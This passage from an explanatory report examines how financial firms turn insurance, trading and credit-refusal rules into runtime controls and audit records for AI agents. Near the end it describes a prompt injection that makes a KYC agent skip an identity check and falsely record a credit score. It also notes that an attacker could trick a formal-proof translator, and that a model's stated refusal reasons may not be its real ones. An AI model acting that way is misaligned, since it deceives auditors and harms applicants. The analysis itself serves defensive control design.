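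2. If it does, establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference.
3. If there is, look for a less discriminatory method that would still meet the insurer's needs.

The insurer should repeat the assessment regularly and whenever it makes a material change to the data or the system. It also has to explain adverse decisions, including the specific information behind them, and cannot withhold the explanation because a vendor's algorithm is secret. A runtime control can compare the sources cited in a refusal letter with those in the agent's log, and would catch a letter that cited a credit report the agent never opened. However, the log would not show how much weight the agent gave a report it did open.

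The department's cybersecurity guidance of October 2024 also applies to banks. It creates no new duties but explains how firms can address AI risks under the state's binding cybersecurity regulation, which requires measures such as access limits and audit trails. The guidance suggests monitoring for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract confidential data, and blocking employees' queries that might expose such data to a public AI service. A guardrail closely fits this description, and a redaction proxy could serve the same purpose. Neither would catch an employee who uploads a photo of a medical file from a personal phone.

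Since 2021, Colorado law has prohibited insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly by characteristics such as race, sex or disability. The law defines discrimination as unfair if the data or algorithm correlates with one of these characteristics and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds what the underlying insurance risk justifies. The state's regulations require insurers to keep an inventory of these algorithms, document their testing and monitor their performance. They first covered life insurers, and in October 2025 the state extended them to health insurers and insurers of private cars.

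### Why unfair discrimination escapes a check on one case

Suppose a home insurer's AI agent decides 2,000 applications, half from ethnic group A and half from group B. The agent does not know any applicant's ethnicity.

| | Group A: applications | Group A: approved | Group B: applications | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer roof | 800 | 720 (90%) | 480 | 432 (90%) |
| Older roof | 200 | 80 (40%) | 520 | 208 (40%) |
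| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,000 | 640 (64%) |

The agent approves 80 per cent of applicants in group A and only 64 per cent in group B. This difference would not be visible in any individual file. When the agent refuses an applicant with an old roof, it accurately gives the roof as the reason, and a policy engine would confirm that the refusal follows the insurer's rules. Running the application again with a different ethnicity would produce the same answer, so that test would not detect the difference either.

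The difference is visible only in totals over enough cases. If each group had 25 applicants, the same rates would mean 20 approvals in group A and 16 in group B, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same difference in rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Even a large gap does not prove unfair discrimination. In this example, both groups have the same approval rate for each type of roof, and the gap exists only because more people in group B have older roofs. Under New York's second step, the insurer would need evidence that older roofs lead to costlier claims. It might find that they do, but that an inspection predicts claims better than age does. Inspecting older roofs and insuring the sound ones would then be the better option under the third step, and would probably narrow the gap.

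Runtime controls can help an insurer check for discrimination. They can keep ethnicity out of the agent's input, although a postcode or surname may still reveal it. They can also record the data, model version and outcome for every application, so that analysts can compare groups later. A behaviour monitor could calculate each group's approval rate weekly and stop the agent if the gap between groups passed a threshold. The insurer would still have to decide whether the gap was justified and what to do about the people it had already refused.

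The monitor would also need data on which group each applicant belonged to, and many insurers do not collect that information. They can estimate race from names and addresses, as Colorado proposed in a 2023 draft rule on testing life insurance. The estimates are often wrong about individuals but can be useful for comparing large groups. Under the draft, an insurer would have had to investigate further if approval rates differed between groups by at least five percentage points and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

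The insurer has to correct the gap by changing the rule or the model and testing the new version on another large set of applications. Having the control approve the next few applicants from group B instead would make ethnicity the reason for the decision, which anti-discrimination law generally forbids. Imsirovic told the NAIC that regulators should look for changes to the rule or model and for retesting, because a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of control.

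### Europe

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. From December 2027, these systems must meet the same requirements for logs, oversight and security as a bank's loan agent. The list does not include systems that price car or home insurance, or agents that only settle claims, so it is narrower than Mills's description of AI for insurance risk assessment as high-risk in general.

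In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, published an opinion on AI systems in insurance that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. The opinion tells supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to these systems and creates no new duties. It says insurers should first assess a system's potential impact, including how many customers it affects and how independently it acts, and then choose proportionate measures for fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security.

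A car insurer's AI agent might estimate repair costs from photographs. Under EIOPA's approach, the insurer would probably need stronger measures if the agent paid claims by itself than if it only prepared estimates for an adjuster. A policy engine could restrict automatic payments by sending every estimate above €1,000 to an adjuster, and a log could record the photographs, the estimate and the adjuster's decision.

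Explanations are harder to provide. If a customer asks why the insurer offered €800 for a damaged door, the log can supply the photographs and the figure, but not the reasoning that connects them. The insurer could have the agent list the parts and hours of labour before it calculates a total. An adjuster could then check each item against the garage's prices, and the customer could dispute specific items.

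## Turning a legal duty into a runtime control

Lawmakers write legal duties for people to interpret, but a runtime control needs a condition that software can evaluate. Some duties translate into such a condition almost completely and others hardly at all.

### Three kinds of duty

A threshold is a limit that software can test, such as a maximum amount of credit. A standard, such as reasonable supervision, requires someone to judge whether a firm did enough in the circumstances. A record duty requires a firm to keep or disclose information, such as its reasons for refusing a loan.

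One rule can contain a threshold, a standard and a record duty. The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), sets a threshold by requiring brokers to reject orders that would exceed a credit limit. It sets a standard by requiring a broker's whole system of controls to be "reasonably designed", and a record duty by requiring the broker to preserve a written description of those controls. Software can confirm that the description is on file, but not that it is accurate. A firm therefore has to sort a rule clause by clause before it decides what to automate.

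### A $10 million credit limit

Suppose a broker lets a hedge fund's agent send orders to a stock exchange. The broker has given the fund a credit limit of $10 million, and the fund has already committed $9.6 million, including orders that the exchange has not yet filled. The agent now sends an order for $0.5 million of shares. The control adds the two amounts:

$9.6 million + $0.5 million = $10.1 million

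This is more than $10 million, so the control must refuse the order. In general, it lets an order through only if

amount already committed + new order ≤ credit limit

The order is far below the limit, so a control that checked each order separately would allow it. But the rule applies to each customer's total, so the control has to keep a running total for each customer.

That total also has to be current. If the agent instead sent two orders for $0.3 million almost simultaneously, either one alone would bring the total to $9.9 million, but both would bring it to $10.2 million. A control that checked both before updating the total would approve both. The control can prevent this by reserving the money for one order before checking the next. The same problem arises if the broker uses separate control systems for two exchanges. SEC staff state in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning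 Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker would have to coordinate such systems, although their answers are not binding.

The control has to act before the trade because an automated system can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

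A credit limit does not catch every mistake. In another of the SEC's examples, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so a credit check gives the same result for both. The rule also requires controls on price and size, such as rejecting orders priced far from the current market. Other violations become visible only after the trade. A fund that trades with itself to create false activity may send orders that each look normal. The SEC lets brokers look for such manipulation afterwards.

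Even the credit check depends on human judgement, because someone has to set the $10 million limit, which the SEC's staff says takes "reasonable business judgment". The broker should look into the customer's finances and trading patterns, document its decision and keep checking that the limit is still appropriate. If the fund lost most of its capital last week, a control that enforces the old limit perfectly could still leave the broker in breach.

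The broker may buy the software from a vendor independent of the fund, but the fund could not supply the control that checks its own agent. Only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits.

### Why reasonable supervision has no formula

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a broker's procedures for reviewing correspondence to suit the broker's business, size, structure and customers. The rule has no equivalent of the $10 million figure.

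Suppose a broker uses an AI assistant to write to customers. When its engineers ask for a number to enforce, the compliance department tells them that a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must read 5 per cent of the messages. Software can easily select the messages and record who read them. However, 5 per cent might be ample for an assistant that tells pension funds when their trades will settle, and far too little for one that discusses retirement savings with individuals. The right share can also change overnight. If three customers complain that the assistant promised them a return, the broker would struggle to justify the same sample the next day, even though neither the rule nor the software has changed.

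A higher number would not show that the supervision is reasonable, since a principal may approve messages without reading them properly. The broker also cannot judge its compliance by results, because the rule concerns how it designs its supervision. One bad message does not prove that the design was unreasonable, and a year without complaints may only mean that customers do not yet know they received bad advice.

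Software can enforce the specific requirements of Rule 3110. A principal must record each review in writing, and supervisors generally may not supervise their own work. A control could keep a review open until a currently registered principal has signed it, and reject the signature of anyone who helped write the message. People still have to judge whether the whole arrangement is reasonable, and they should write down why they chose it.

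### Financial rules as proofs in Lean

A more ambitious approach is to express a firm's policies as mathematical statements and require a proof that each action complies before it is taken. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system for this called the Lean-Agent Protocol. Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step of a proof.

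Before the agent starts work, a compliance officer writes a limit in plain English, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI model from Harmonic, translates the limit into Lean. Lean's kernel checks the translation for logical errors, and Aristotle fixes any the kernel finds.

When the agent later requests a trade, the system intercepts the tool call and adds current figures, such as the available capital. It then forms the statement that this trade satisfies every stored rule. The trade goes ahead if the kernel can verify a proof of that statement; otherwise, the system blocks it and logs the failed proof.

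For the hedge fund's order, the system would have to prove that 9.6 + 0.5 ≤ 10, which is false, so it would block the order. An ordinary policy engine would get the same answer from a single comparison. Proofs are more useful for showing that a whole set of rules behaves correctly. Rashie cites Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules. Its developers used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the software evaluates them in. A broker with hundreds of overlapping limits could benefit from a similar guarantee.

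#### What the proof leaves to people

The proof shows that a trade satisfies a formula, but not that the formula matches what the compliance officer meant. The 10 per cent limit has at least two readings:

- each trade ≤ 10% of available capital
- all of the day's trades together ≤ 10% of available capital

If the firm has $100 million in capital and the agent has already traded $7 million, the system would allow a further $6 million trade under the limit on each trade. It would block the same trade under the daily limit, because the total would reach $13 million. Both formulas are valid Lean, so the kernel would accept either. Someone also has to decide whether "available capital" includes money the firm could borrow, and whether to use this morning's figure or the current one.

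Rashie acknowledges part of this problem, calling Aristotle's output correct "relative to the formalized problem statement" and the translation the system's main vulnerability. An attacker who got Aristotle to label a forbidden action as a permitted one could obtain a valid proof for it.

The paper reports no tests of the complete system. In the first phase of Rashie's plan, the system would run without blocking anything, and staff would compare its verdicts with human compliance reviews to measure how often the translation is wrong. A broker would need that error rate before relying on the system. The paper's figure of 5 microseconds per check is Amazon's average for Cedar, so it excludes the time to look up the firm's capital or turn a trade into a statement.

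Rashie overstates the case in claiming that the protocol directly satisfies Rules 15c3-5 and 3110. The protocol cannot choose a suitable credit limit, and it cannot prove that supervision is reasonable, because no formula defines reasonable supervision. The requirement for exclusive control concerns who can monitor and adjust the control, so it does not support Rashie's argument that a filter fails it by blocking only 99.9 per cent of forbidden trades. Rule 15c3-5 requires a reasonable design, not certainty. A better argument is that a filter with a known error rate is hard to call reasonable when a simple comparison would enforce the limit exactly.

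The protocol also tries to help with disclosure. If it blocks a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for their income, a language model turns the failed proof into a plain explanation. The failed condition is a sound starting point for the letter to the applicant, but the lender has to check that the letter gives the right reason, because a model writes the text.

### The case for shared mappings

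Many firms face the same rules, so they could share the work of translating them into controls. This work produces a mapping, which is a table or method that links a legal duty to the controls meant to meet it and the evidence those controls leave.

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, argues for shared controls in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally. According to FINOS, firms duplicate costs when each one translates broad expectations into its own controls, and nobody can compare the results. If 40 banks separately work out how to limit a loan agent's permissions, they pay for much the same work 40 times, and an examiner who visits two of them may find two different tests. FINOS wants the Board to recognise open libraries of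 machine-readable controls as a legitimate way to put its recommendations into practice.

The argument is convincing for work that varies little between firms, such as deciding what a log of tool calls should contain. It is weaker for credit limits and sampling rates, which depend on a firm's own customers. Any mistake in a shared translation also reaches every firm that copies it. FINOS gives no figures for the duplicated cost, and it maintains one of the libraries it wants the Board to recognise.

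### The Treasury-backed framework

On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it adapts NIST's general AI framework to the operations, regulation and customers of financial firms. More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it.

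Its core is a matrix of 230 control objectives, each stating what a control must achieve but not how. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage, the four functions in NIST's framework. A firm first completes a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. A firm at the first stage considers 21 objectives, and the number rises with each stage to all 230 for a firm that uses AI throughout its business. For each objective, a reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence.

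The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board, presents these objectives as a practical layer beneath NIST's broader categories. Some are still too broad for an engineer to program. Under objective GV-1.1.1, for example, a firm identifies the laws that apply to its AI and builds them into its policies and operations. The broker in the earlier example would still have to find Rule 15c3-5, choose the $10 million limit and build a check that keeps a running total.

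KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells help with adopting it, warns that the sample controls and evidence do not guarantee that a firm will satisfy regulators or auditors. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler still expects examiners to base their questions on the framework, such as who owns a control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. Even if examiners use a different framework, a firm that can answer those questions would be better prepared.

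### FINOS's framework and controls as code

Version 2.0 of FINOS's AI Governance Framework, which FINOS (2025) announced on 12 November, lists 46 risks and mitigations and cross-references seven other frameworks. It added six pairs of risks and mitigations for agents, covering threats such as an attacker planting false information in an agent's memory.

FINOS also wants firms to express controls as code, so that software can check them. FINOS's *Governance as Code* sets out the process, with loan approval as its demonstration:

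1. The firm chooses the relevant risks and mitigations from the catalogue.
2. Engineers describe the system in a file that software can read, using a format called CALM, and attach the required controls to its parts.
3. Each time they build a new version, an automatic check compares it with the firm's policy and can stop its release.
4. In operation, other software enforces the controls, holds decisions that need a person's approval and records each step.

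For the loan agent, the approved file might require all credit report requests to go through a gateway. If an engineer added a direct connection to the credit bureau, the check could stop the new version before it reached a customer. The check is much faster than waiting for an auditor to compare a diagram with the running system, but it is less reliable if someone makes the connection outside the normal build process. FINOS intends firms to keep comparing deployed code with the approved version, but that comparison covers only the systems the firm has connected to it.

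Mappings also go out of date. FINOS's list of mapped rules still includes SR 11-7, the guidance on bank models that US agencies replaced in April 2026. The Treasury-backed framework, released two months before the change, also draws on SR 11-7. A bank cannot simply replace SR 11-7 with its successor, SR 26-2, in its mapping, because the new guidance excludes generative AI and agents. A control on the loan agent that a bank mapped to SR 11-7 may now have no direct counterpart in the federal guidance on models.

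### One data leak traced through both frameworks

Suppose the loan agent sends payslips to a language model on another company's servers, and each payslip shows the applicant's tax number. The bank wants to keep those numbers within its systems. The table traces this risk through both frameworks. The bank chose the runtime control and the evidence in the last two rows, and neither framework prescribes them.

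| Step | Treasury-backed framework | FINOS framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Measure 2.10.1: examine and document privacy risks, and prepare to manage incidents such as data breaches | AIR-RC-001: information leaked to a hosted model |
| Link to a control | The bank decides how to manage the risk | AIR-DET-001: data leakage prevention and detection |
| Runtime control | A redaction proxy replaces tax numbers before the text leaves the bank | The same redaction proxy |
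| Evidence | The privacy assessment, the incident plan, the proxy's log and test results | The proxy's log and test results |

Measure 2.10.1, which Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises, covers the work of staff as well as the software. The redaction proxy can reduce the risk, but staff have to write the privacy assessment and decide who will inform customers after a breach.

The FINOS entries are closer to engineering, but they still require judgement. One FINOS mapping lists this risk and this mitigation under cybersecurity and data protection, alongside many others, without pairing them. The same list includes encryption of stored data, which would not prevent this leak because the model has to receive the payslip as readable text. A bank that chose a mitigation only for its heading could encrypt its entire archive and still send out every tax number.

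The proxy's log can provide evidence by recording which document the proxy processed, which kinds of data it replaced and which version of its rules it used, without storing the tax numbers themselves. But the log cannot list numbers that the proxy failed to recognise. To find such failures, the bank could regularly send payslips with invented tax numbers through the proxy and check whether any remain in the output.

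### Does a mapped control mean that the firm complies?

A firm may be tempted to reason, "This control is mapped to the rule, so we comply." For that conclusion to follow, four further premises have to be true:

1. The rule has a definite test.
2. The control applies that test.
3. Every relevant action reaches the control.
4. The control worked throughout the period.

#### A definite test

Rule 3110 contains no definite test of reasonable supervision, and even Rule 15c3-5 does not specify the dollar limit. A broker could set the limit itself, say at $10 million, and have its software test every order against it. This works if the broker can justify the number. If it gave the same limit to a customer who could never pay that much, the software would be enforcing the wrong test.

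#### The right test

A link in a mapping may mean only that a rule and a control overlap. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) grades each link between NIST's AI framework and its own controls. It marks one NIST heading as a "subset of" one control, but records only that the heading "intersects with" two others. Similarly, a broker could map a $1 million cap on individual orders to Rule 15c3-5 because both concern order size, but the cap would let through the hedge fund's order for $0.5 million.

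The broker can answer this objection by testing the control. Compliance staff could write cases with known answers, including an order that exactly reaches the limit, one that exceeds it by a dollar and two that arrive together. Passing every case would be much better evidence than a row in a table, although the cases depend on how well the staff understood the rule.

#### Every relevant action

A credit check, however accurate, cannot stop an order that bypasses it. The SEC adopted its rule partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, a practice known as naked access. These brokers could be unaware of trades made in their own names.

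The broker might reply that its gateway holds the only credentials the exchange will accept, so the agent has no other route. The broker can test this by comparing the exchange's reports of completed trades with the gateway's log. A trade that appears only in the exchange's reports must have bypassed the check. The rule already requires surveillance staff to receive these reports immediately, so the comparison should be practical. However, it would find a bypass only after the trade and would miss unchecked orders that the exchange never filled.

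#### The whole period

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company distinguishes controls that are "suitably designed" from controls that are "operating effectively". A mapping can support a claim about design but, like a policy document, cannot show that the control was running.

The broker can reply with records and repeated tests. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of these controls as the basis for the chief executive's annual certification. For a credit limit, the broker can also recalculate every decision from the recorded total, order and limit. If the gateway's log has no gaps and every result matches, the broker has strong evidence that the check ran correctly all year. The recalculation would not reveal a wrong total, so the broker must also compare the recorded totals with its accounts.

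Even if all four premises hold, they establish compliance only with the part of the rule that the control tests. The Cyber Risk Institute notes that, according to the Financial Stability Board's report, adopting the report's recommended practices does not release a firm from local legal requirements. Under Rule 15c3-5, the broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. A broker that refused every excessive order would still break the rule if it skipped the annual review.

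## Records that can show an auditor what an AI system did

Months after a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may complain or an examiner may select the file for review. The bank then has to show why it refused that particular person, even if an AI agent did most of the work. US law on credit refusals is a good guide to how detailed the record has to be.

### The reasons a lender must give

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains Regulation B, the binding US rule on credit refusals. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must give specific reasons or explain how to request them. It is not enough to cite the lender's internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

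Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. But it must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

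With a conventional scoring system, a lender can find the principal reason by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, which is one of the methods the commentary accepts. Suppose the pass mark is 140 points:

| Factor | Average points of people who just passed | This applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 48 | 2 |
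| Length of credit history | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 140 | 110 | 30 |

The applicant's debts account for 25 of the 30 missing points, so they are the principal reason. A letter that cited only the credit history would be inaccurate, although that score was also below average.

The loan agent reads payslips and bank statements without calculating points, so its recommendations are harder to explain. It may first request a score from a conventional model. When a lender combines scoring with a separate review of the file, the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline. The bank's record must therefore show which stage led to the refusal.

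The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these requirements to AI. It warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real reason. In one example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. A letter citing insufficient projected income would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed the profession was related to future income.

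The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. It did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice, according to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The circular was never binding, and the duty it explained comes from Regulation B, which remains in force. A bank could still face the circular's arguments in court, since NCLC (2025) explains to consumer lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn guidance.

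Two amendments in 2026 also left this duty in place. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect in July, concerns discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. The other, which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises, removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect and report on small-business loans. It does not affect the duty to give reasons in the letter to the applicant.

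### Why debugging logs fall short

An engineer's log might show that a credit report tool ran at 10:42, took 0.8 seconds and returned no error. To check a loan refusal letter, an auditor also needs to know whose report the tool fetched, what it contained, which lending policy applied and which facts led to the recommendation. In their deployment, Guda and colleagues found that no agent framework produced such a record by itself.

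The difficulty grows when several agents share the work. One agent might fetch documents, a second interpret them, and a third combine the results into a recommendation. Separate logs of their model calls might not show that the third agent relied on a figure the second had misread. The team therefore treated the messages between agents as the main evidence.

Human records had not been reliable either. Before the institution deployed the agents, its reviewers worked in several systems and wrote free-form notes. For some cases, nobody could reconstruct the factors behind a rejection.

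### Five conditions for an auditable case

The institution used agents to check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product, a process called Know Your Customer (KYC). A coordinating agent directed four others in a fixed order. They verified identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, checked whether a policy on bank transfers applied, and determined whether the applicant needed an extra identity check. The coordinating agent then recommended accepting the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person, and listed its reasons.

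Guda and colleagues used this work to derive five conditions that every case should meet. They write a case as c and its trace as E(c) = ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩, where each e is one step.

| Condition | Test | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| C₁, one case number | Every event in E(c) carries the number c, and the sequence has no gaps | The log shows a credit check but not whose |
| C₂, least privilege | Every tool call uses a capability on the list for that agent's role and workflow | The agent that verifies passports changes a credit limit |
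| C₃, current policy | Every policy in the trace had approval and was in effect at the time | The agent applies last year's rules |
| C₄, redaction before the model | Every request to a model contains only redacted fields and no personal data | A model on another company's servers receives a tax number |
| C₅, reconstruction | The trace yields the tools, policy, redaction record and factors behind the decision | The log shows a rejection but no reasons |

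Under the fourth condition, the models received a few extracted fields instead of whole documents, so they could not handle cases that depended on anything else in the documents. Those cases went to human reviewers.

### Releasing a decision only when its record is complete

The paper also presents an algorithm that withholds each decision until software has checked its trace:

1. The software gives the application a case number, which every later log entry carries.
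2. It extracts the fields it needs from the applicant's documents, removes personal data or replaces it with labels, and discards any free text.
3. It looks for a policy that staff have approved and that is in effect today. If several qualify, it chooses the one with the highest version number.
4. Before each tool call, it checks the agent's permission, the type of data involved and the policy. It logs the call before the tool runs and the result afterwards.
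5. It records the decision and the factors behind it.
6. It retrieves every entry with the case number and tests whether they form a complete record that meets all five conditions.
7. If they do, it releases the decision. Otherwise, it sends the case to a human reviewer.

Numbering the entries lets the software detect omissions. If a case has entries 1, 2, 3 and 5, entry 4 is missing. If the system crashes while a tool is running, the log contains the start of the call but not its result.

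Regulation B's 30-day limit still applies while a case waits for a reviewer.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Guda and colleagues call a case compliant if it meets all five conditions, which they write as

Φ(c) = C₁(c) ∧ C₂(c) ∧ C₃(c) ∧ C₄(c) ∧ C₅(c)

Their theorem is that, under certain assumptions,

the algorithm marks case c complete ⇔ Φ(c)

In other words, the algorithm passes every case that meets the conditions and no others. The proof works through the tests in step 6 and shows that at least one of them fails whenever a condition does not hold. It is short because the last test checks the conditions directly. The theorem is most useful for its assumptions, which a bank can examine one by one:

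| Assumption | What must be true | What the algorithm could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| A1, mediation | Every tool call and model call passes through the controls | A credit report that an engineer's script fetched directly |
| A2, complete entries | Log entries contain every detail that the conditions test | A tool call with no record of the permission it used |
| A3, correct checks | Permissions, policy approvals and redaction results are right | A tax number that the redaction software did not recognise |
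| A4, location | The extraction and redaction software runs where the bank may process the data | Payslips that went to a redaction service in the wrong country |
| A5, intact log | Nobody can delete or change entries unnoticed | A refusal whose evidence an employee rewrote |

In practice, the first assumption is the most likely to fail, according to the paper.

If all five hold, the theorem proves that the record agrees with the checks. The proof assumes that the checks are correct, and it does not show that the decision was right. If an administrator mistakenly gave the passport agent permission to change credit limits, any such change would count as permitted and the algorithm would mark the case complete. An agent acting within proper permissions could also reject the wrong person, and its record would still be complete and accurate.

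Prompt injection can leave a complete record too. Suppose the policy requires an extra identity check for credit scores below 700. An attacker hides an instruction in an extracted field, such as the employer's name, and the agent skips the check for an applicant with a score of 650. Guda and colleagues propose comparing the recorded factors with those the policy requires, which would expose the missing check. But if the instruction also makes the agent record the score as 720, the record shows no violation, and the auditor would have to compare the recorded score with the credit bureau's original reply to find the discrepancy.

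This limitation matters most for the refusal letter. The fifth condition requires the trace to contain the factors behind the decision, but if a language model wrote that list, they may not be the factors that determined its recommendation. The record would be complete, but the letter could still breach Regulation B. A lender can test for this by rerunning some refused applications with the stated factor changed. If the stated factor is a short credit history, and the agent still recommends refusal when the history is ten years longer, that factor was not the only reason and may not have been a reason.

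The team has published working code for the algorithm. Its tests generate random cases and confirm that the algorithm marks a case complete exactly when Φ(c) holds. This is evidence that the code matches the theorem, but the code runs on invented data and is separate from the institution's system.

#### Do the conditions also save money?

Guda and colleagues argue that two of the conditions improve performance as well as compliance. The argument is convincing for case numbers. If a case has 60 log entries, software can look them up by case number, so the work does not increase as the rest of the log grows.

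The argument for least privilege is weaker. If an outside service accepts R requests an hour and each case needs d of them, the system can handle at most

R / d cases an hour

The service with the lowest result sets the limit for the whole system. For example, if a credit bureau accepts 600 requests an hour and each case needs two, the limit is 300 cases an hour. According to the paper, least privilege keeps d low by restricting the tools an agent can use. However, least privilege doesn't limit how often the agent uses them. An agent that made three permitted requests per case instead of two would reduce the limit to 200 cases an hour, so the lender would also need a cap on requests.

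### What happened in production

About four in five cases finished the same day, whereas the median had previously been two to three days. But applicants whose files needed a human reviewer could wait up to a week.

The paper's formula for the average time simplifies to

average time = L + (1 − p)W

where L is the automatic processing time, p is the share of cases that finish automatically and W is the wait for human review. If p is 0.8 and W is seven days, human review adds 1.4 days to the average. Making the agents faster would barely change that, but referring fewer cases would.

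These results do not test the release algorithm. The paper matches the four design patterns from the live system to the first four conditions and none to the fifth. After the team added case numbers, internal auditors could reconstruct the tool calls for any case, but the paper does not report that software withheld decisions with incomplete records. Outsiders can't check the account of what went wrong because the institution's records are confidential.

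#### The outdated policy

The release algorithm might not have caught the deployment's worst failure, in which agents kept applying an identity check that the compliance team had dropped. The old policy was still the latest version with staff approval, so unless someone had entered an end date for it, step 3 would have selected it and step 6 would have marked the cases complete.

Guda and colleagues suggest that when a new version of a policy arrives, the software should send affected cases to human reviewers until staff approve the new version. This would prevent agents from applying the old policy unnoticed, but reviewers would receive 300 extra cases if approval took three days and the change affected 100 cases a day.

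The paper is inconsistent about the cause of this failure. Its section on failures attributes the delay to a staff sign-off that was already in place, but its description of the live system presents the sign-off as a remedy introduced after the failure. A bank that wants to copy the design has to plan for the delay if the sign-off caused the failure. If the sign-off was the remedy, the original problem was probably that nobody controlled which version the agents used.

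#### Tools without case numbers

Adding case numbers also meant retesting and revalidating every existing tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers have to plan for case numbers before they build a tool, because a logging system cannot add them afterwards. A bank that buys its tools could require support for case numbers in the contract. In the published code, the tool servers reject any call without a case number, so a forgotten number does not leave a gap in the evidence.

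#### Applicants who never became cases

About one in nine legitimate applicants could not use the system because it required both a working mobile number and a working email address, and they had only one. Typically they had lost access to an old email account or could not remember which one they had registered. The team considered making an exception, but a single channel was not secure enough and a separate recovery process would have cost too much.

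Same-day service therefore reached a smaller share of people than the headline figure of 80 per cent. Of every 900 people who tried to apply, about 100 could not enter the system and about 640, or 71 per cent, got a result the same day.

Even complete case records would not reveal this problem, because applicants who drop out before the first log entry never become cases. The lender has to count them separately. If an unfinished form counts as an application under Regulation B, the lender generally has 30 days to tell the applicant what is missing or to notify them of a decision.

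It is unclear whether excluding these people would be unlawful discrimination. If older people were more likely to have only one contact channel, for example, the requirement would exclude them at a higher rate without mentioning age. The 2026 amendment to Regulation B states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims based only on such unequal effects. Courts may not accept this reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), and state laws may still allow such claims.

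### Recording who had authority

A case number suits a loan application because the application concerns one applicant, but a financial firm's security team often starts from an alert, which may concern thousands of customers or none. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for these teams that links each action to the authority behind it.

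When a person, an alert or a schedule starts a piece of work, the system creates a record called a Security Context. It lists the organisation, the user and their role, the data and tools the work may use, and an expiry time. Nobody can change it during the work, and later components may receive narrower permissions but never broader ones. The system checks it whenever an agent retrieves a document, calls a tool, uses stored memory or writes a report. If the Security Context is missing, the system refuses the request. It logs every refusal, along with the rule that the request broke.

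In one example, an agent examines an email that requests a transfer of €184,000 and seems to impersonate a client. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71. It recommends holding the payment and drafting an incident notice for regulators, and the work stops until an analyst countersigns. A named person must approve any action that is hard to reverse or affects customers, and must record a justification.

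A lender could attach a case number and a Security Context to every tool call. An auditor could then use the case number to find the evidence for a given applicant, and the Security Context to find who had authority for a given action. The Security Context would have been useful at Guda and colleagues' institution, where agents ran on accounts with overly broad access.

Fatouros and colleagues have set targets for testing their design but have not yet tested it. For instance, the system must refuse every out-of-scope request in a test suite, and at least 90 per cent of the claims in its reports must link to evidence. The 90 per cent target is too low for a report to a regulator, because a report with 20 claims could pass with two of them unsupported. The Security Context does not stop a prompt injection that keeps the agent within its permitted scope, so the design relies on guardrails and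 human review for such cases.

### Full records and limits on personal data

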